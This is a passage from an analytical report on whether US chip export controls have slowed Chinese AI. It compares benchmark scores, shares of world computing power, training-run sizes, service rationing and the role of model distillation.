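| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| Translating programs into other languages (PortBench) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
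| Exploiting flaws in a web browser (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

Models have nearly solved the first two tests, so their scores can differ only slightly. PortBench is also harder for companies to train for because CAISI keeps it private.

Artificial Analysis made its index harder in late October 2026 by adding real software projects, research tasks and more private questions. In the newest ranking, the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, or 28% less. 祁瑞峰 (2026) points out in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was fourth in the world on the old version and is twelfth on the new one. Most of that drop therefore came from the change of test, though the new test may show a gap that the old one missed.

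The ranking uses points rather than months, so it isn't directly comparable with July's figures. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. That gap would be slightly longer than the average since 2023, but much shorter than the longest.

### Shares of the world's computing power

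The gap in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI bases this on customs records, which work well because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. According to 何映辰's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

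The same report says that China has about 18% of the chips. Because China has 10% of the computing power, its average AI chip is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. This fits with four years of rules that mostly limited the speed of each chip.

These shares count chips by location rather than by user, so a server in Johor that ByteDance rents counts as Malaysian. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a separate estimate, counts chips by owner, but it also leaves out rented chips, as well as smuggled ones. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of all the computing power in China at the end of 2025. Federal Reserve (2026) staff likewise treat their figures for China as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems.

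But rented and smuggled chips do not come close to closing the gap. The Institute for Progress included both when it estimated that Chinese companies would have access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s by the end of 2026, a fifth of what Nvidia alone is making this year.

A country's share of AI compute is also a poor measure of what its best developers have. OpenAI, Anthropic and their closest rivals use less than half of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Much of the rest goes to recommending videos, placing advertisements or serving ordinary business customers. If Chinese companies used a larger part of their chips to develop models than American companies do, the gap between the two countries' leading developers would be smaller than 72 to 10. But China also has more developers sharing its chips. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench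 is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions and dozens of capable Chinese companies. Having more developers makes China less dependent on any one company, but leaves each with fewer of its scarce chips.

### The largest training runs

Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used to train a model, so researchers have to estimate it. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* counts later adjustments to the model as well as the main training. Researchers can estimate the total from the hardware and how long it ran, or from the size of the model and the amount of data.

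DeepSeek published both the chip time and the amount of data used to train V3, so outsiders can estimate its training compute in two ways and compare the results. Its 2.664 million chip-hours at 39% of peak 16-bit speed come to 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Multiplying six operations by 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI's figure is 3.4 × 10²⁴. For most of the largest models, outsiders know neither the hardware nor the data, and Epoch AI calls several of its estimates speculative.

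| Model | Release | Operations (× 10²⁴) | Confidence | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 21 | Likely | 126 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 500 | Speculative | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (China) | July 2025 | 4.8 | Likely | 145 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max (China) | September 2025 | 15 | Speculative | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 145 |

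Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used about three quarters as much computing power as GPT-4 did two and a half years earlier. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 33 times as much as Qwen3-Max.

But the models' scores differ much less than the computing power used to train them. Grok 4 used about 100 times as much as Qwen3-235B and scored only two points higher, well within the margin of error. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the computing power. The size of a training run is therefore a poor guide to quality when comparing models from different companies. It probably matters more within one company, which can apply the same methods and data on a larger scale.

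These estimates end in 2025, and companies in both countries have trained much larger models since. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as Qwen3-Max. scaling01 repeats a rumour that Mythos, an American model, has 10 trillion.

A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 160,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed. China has enough chips to do this many times over, but a single company would need to have enough of them together. With the 20,000 or so chips that Liang Wenfeng reportedly mentioned to investors, DeepSeek would need two years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

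### Rationing, prices and delays

A company without enough chips may also have to turn customers away. The evidence comes from company announcements, which don't use a common measure. In February 2025, soon after R1 made it famous, DeepSeek stopped selling prepaid credit to developers for almost three weeks because it was short of server capacity. In January 2026, Z.ai cut daily sales of its coding subscription by 80%, and in February it raised the price by at least 30%. The most recent signs are the reported delay of GLM-5.5 and the possible delay of Kimi K4.

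American companies ration their services too. Anthropic introduced weekly limits for its subscribers in August 2025, although no export control stops it from buying chips. Such a limit shows that demand grew faster than the company could add computing power, which is common for popular products. Limits at Chinese companies would be better evidence of a lasting shortage if they stayed in place longer than those at American companies with similar growth, or if the Chinese companies could not remove them even by paying more for chips.

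Delays are also ambiguous because companies postpone models for many reasons. Of the four measures, delays are the closest to what users notice but the least informative about the effect of the controls.

### Why the cause is hard to find

BIS issued the first chip rule less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. American companies then began spending heavily on AI. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after growing even faster in 2023. Much of the American lead in computing power might therefore have appeared even without the controls.

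The United States also has far more money for AI. Caixin Global puts American private investment at $285.9 billion in a year, and Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. If AI companies bought chips in proportion to that revenue, the American lead in chips would be about ten to one, larger than the actual lead of about seven to one. AI revenue is only a rough guide to what companies can buy, because Alibaba and Tencent can also pay for chips with profits from shopping and games. Even so, a large gap in chips is not proof that the controls caused it, since a difference in revenue could also produce one.

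There is better evidence that the controls reduced China's supply. Sellers asked BIS for permission to send 3.4 million AI chips to China. If those were all as fast as an H200, they would have added almost three quarters to the computing power that Chinese companies are expected to have at the end of 2026. The sellers may have asked for more than they needed, and since 2025 Beijing has also kept American chips out, but Chinese companies clearly wanted to buy many more chips than they got.

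More chips would not necessarily have made Chinese models the best in the world. The French company Mistral can buy any Nvidia chip it can afford, but its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, while Alibaba's Qwen3, released a week earlier, scored 139. Talent, money and strategy also matter, and China is stronger than Europe in some of these.

A common way to separate one cause from the others is to compare companies that a rule hits hard with similar ones that it hardly affects:

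effect = (change for exposed companies) − (change for less exposed companies)

Suppose the time between major releases grows from six months to ten for start-ups that rent chips abroad, and from six to eight for companies with their own chips. The loss of rented chips would then account for an estimated two of the start-ups' four extra months, because companies with their own chips also slowed by two months.

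*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, makes this kind of comparison for American companies, between suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to US export controls and other firms. The affected suppliers lost a total of $130 billion in market value, and their profits, bank loans and employment fell. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not target. The study is good evidence that export controls are costly for American suppliers. However, it covers many kinds of technology, so it does not isolate the effect of the chip rules, and it cannot show whether Chinese AI would have advanced faster without them.

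It is hard to measure the effect of the controls by comparing Chinese AI companies that are more exposed to them with those that are less exposed. Only a dozen or so companies are important, and they affect one another. If Alibaba loses chips, the start-ups that rent from it may lose them too, and if DeepSeek publishes a method that saves computing power, all the companies can use it. The difference between the two groups would then be smaller than the true effect.

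Share prices are a poor measure of the controls' effect because enthusiasm for AI has been strong enough to hide almost any loss from them. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025, so it is among the Chinese companies most exposed to the controls. Yet CAISI notes that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its stock market debut in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Patents and scientific papers are not much better measures, because companies can produce both without large training runs. China already accounts for 41% of the most influential AI papers, according to Caixin Global.

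The rule on renting may be a better test, since it affects companies like Moonshot much more than those with their own data centres. But Moonshot also lost access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at about the same time, which makes the rule's effect harder to isolate.

### What can hide a shortage of chips

If the American lead in computing power is about seven to one, and computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, China is a little over two years behind in computing power (2.5^2.15 ≈ 7.2). Its models were only four to eight months behind in mid-2026, so something must make up most of the difference.

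Bloomberg Intelligence contrasts Chinese companies' more efficient methods with American companies' heavy use of Nvidia chips. This advantage is unlikely to last, because Chinese companies publish many of their methods, while leading American companies keep most of theirs secret. If both countries' methods become twice as efficient, the ratio between the two countries stays at seven to one.

Reproducing an advance also costs less than making it first. The first company has to pay for the experiments that fail, while later companies know that the goal is possible and often roughly how to reach it.

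Anyone with suitable chips can run a model whose parameters are public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 on its own H200s, B200s and B300s. Foreign users can therefore get fast service from a Chinese model even if its developer has too few chips to provide it. This helps the model spread, but the developer may earn nothing from that use and gets no more chips for training.

Open publication also affects how people measure the gap. Epoch AI finds that the best models with published parameters have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Most of the leading models with published parameters are Chinese, so this lag indirectly measures the gap between the US and China, but it leaves out any Chinese model that is not public.

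A company can also distil a rival's stronger model by training its own model on the stronger model's answers, and so benefit from work already done on the rival's chips. Buying 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each, about the size of the set DeepSeek used to train its small models, would cost $80,000 at $20 per million tokens. The main training of DeepSeek's V3 cost more than $5 million. None of the chip rules applies to distillation, because no chip crosses a border.

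On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using it to build competing models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, treats it as a hostile act. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

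According to Reuters, an unnamed US official said the government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Some evidence supports the American view. scaling01 found that Chinese companies' scores on the Artificial Analysis index began to rise faster than American companies' scores between August and October 2025, even though the Chinese companies had less computing power. Distillation could explain that. But scaling01 does not consider its estimate very good and lists other possible reasons: following is easier than leading, companies can train for well-known public tests, and the comparison included only the two fastest-growing Chinese companies.

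Kimi K3's cybersecurity results are another clue. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports ExploitBench scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the leading American models, and suggests distillation as an explanation for the gap. The public versions of American models have safeguards against requests for exploits, so a company that trains on their answers would have few good examples to learn from. But Moonshot may also have put little effort into this skill, and its published results included no cybersecurity tests.

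Distillation cannot replace most of the computing power a developer needs. Moonshot still had to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters before the model could learn much from another model's answers, and it also needs chips to run the model. Distillation is much more useful for getting close to the leader quickly than for overtaking it, which fits what Chinese companies have achieved so far.

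### Do the controls work?

The best evidence for tighter controls comes from computing power and the size of training runs. The chip rules restrict hardware, so it makes sense to judge them first by how much hardware China has. China is far behind on that measure, its average chip is slow, and executives at DeepSeek and Tencent have said they need more hardware. On this view, the effect on model quality would come later, because companies can rely for a while on existing chip stocks, better methods and distillation. The Institute for Progress and the House Select Committee on China both make this argument from total computing power.

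This argument may become stronger if AI does more of the work of improving AI. A company with ten times as many chips could then run ten times as many automated researchers, and good ideas from a small team would matter less. 祁瑞峰 thinks AI's role in improving AI could be an important reason why American companies have pulled ahead again. But the December ranking is weak evidence that this has already begun, because it followed a change of test.

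The weakness in supporters' argument is that they can show that China has few chips, but not how much smaller the gap would be without the controls. They also have to explain why Chinese models kept getting closer to American ones while the American share of computing power was growing. They can reasonably answer that the effect is delayed, but that answer becomes less convincing each year the models stay close.

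Others think the controls could have worked but came too late and leaked. Of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents in the Institute for Progress's estimate, about two million are rented or smuggled, which adds more than three quarters to the 2.6 million that Chinese companies would otherwise have had. BIS also restricted the H800, the H20 and HBM only after Chinese companies had bought them in large quantities.

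People who accept all of this can still disagree about whether tighter rules would work. Better enforcement should help if the leaks are the problem, and the rule on renting is a serious attempt to close the largest one. But if every rule leaks for a year or two before BIS reacts, the next one may too. The figures for smuggling and renting are also among the least certain in the debate, so nobody can say precisely how much a tighter rule would achieve.

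Critics such as Jensen Huang argue that the controls cost American companies more than the United States gains. Their main evidence is the small gap in quality between American and Chinese models. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. If that is right, four years of controls gave the United States a lead of a few months at most. For that lead, American companies gave up a large market and, critics say, helped Chinese chipmakers find customers. The New York Fed study adds evidence that suppliers in general do suffer such losses.

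The controls have hurt Nvidia less than Huang's $50 billion figure for the Chinese market suggests. That figure is about 11% of Nvidia's revenue at its latest quarterly rate. As long as Nvidia could sell every chip it made, those that did not go to China mostly went to other buyers, so the controls changed who got the chips more than how many Nvidia sold. The loss would be larger if demand elsewhere weakened, or if Chinese companies became so used to Huawei's software that they did not return to Nvidia.

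A lead of a few months can also matter more than critics suggest. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, almost three times GLM-5.2's score. A government that gets such a tool half a year early has time to repair its own systems before others have one. Half a year matters much less if the lead is mainly useful for selling chatbots.
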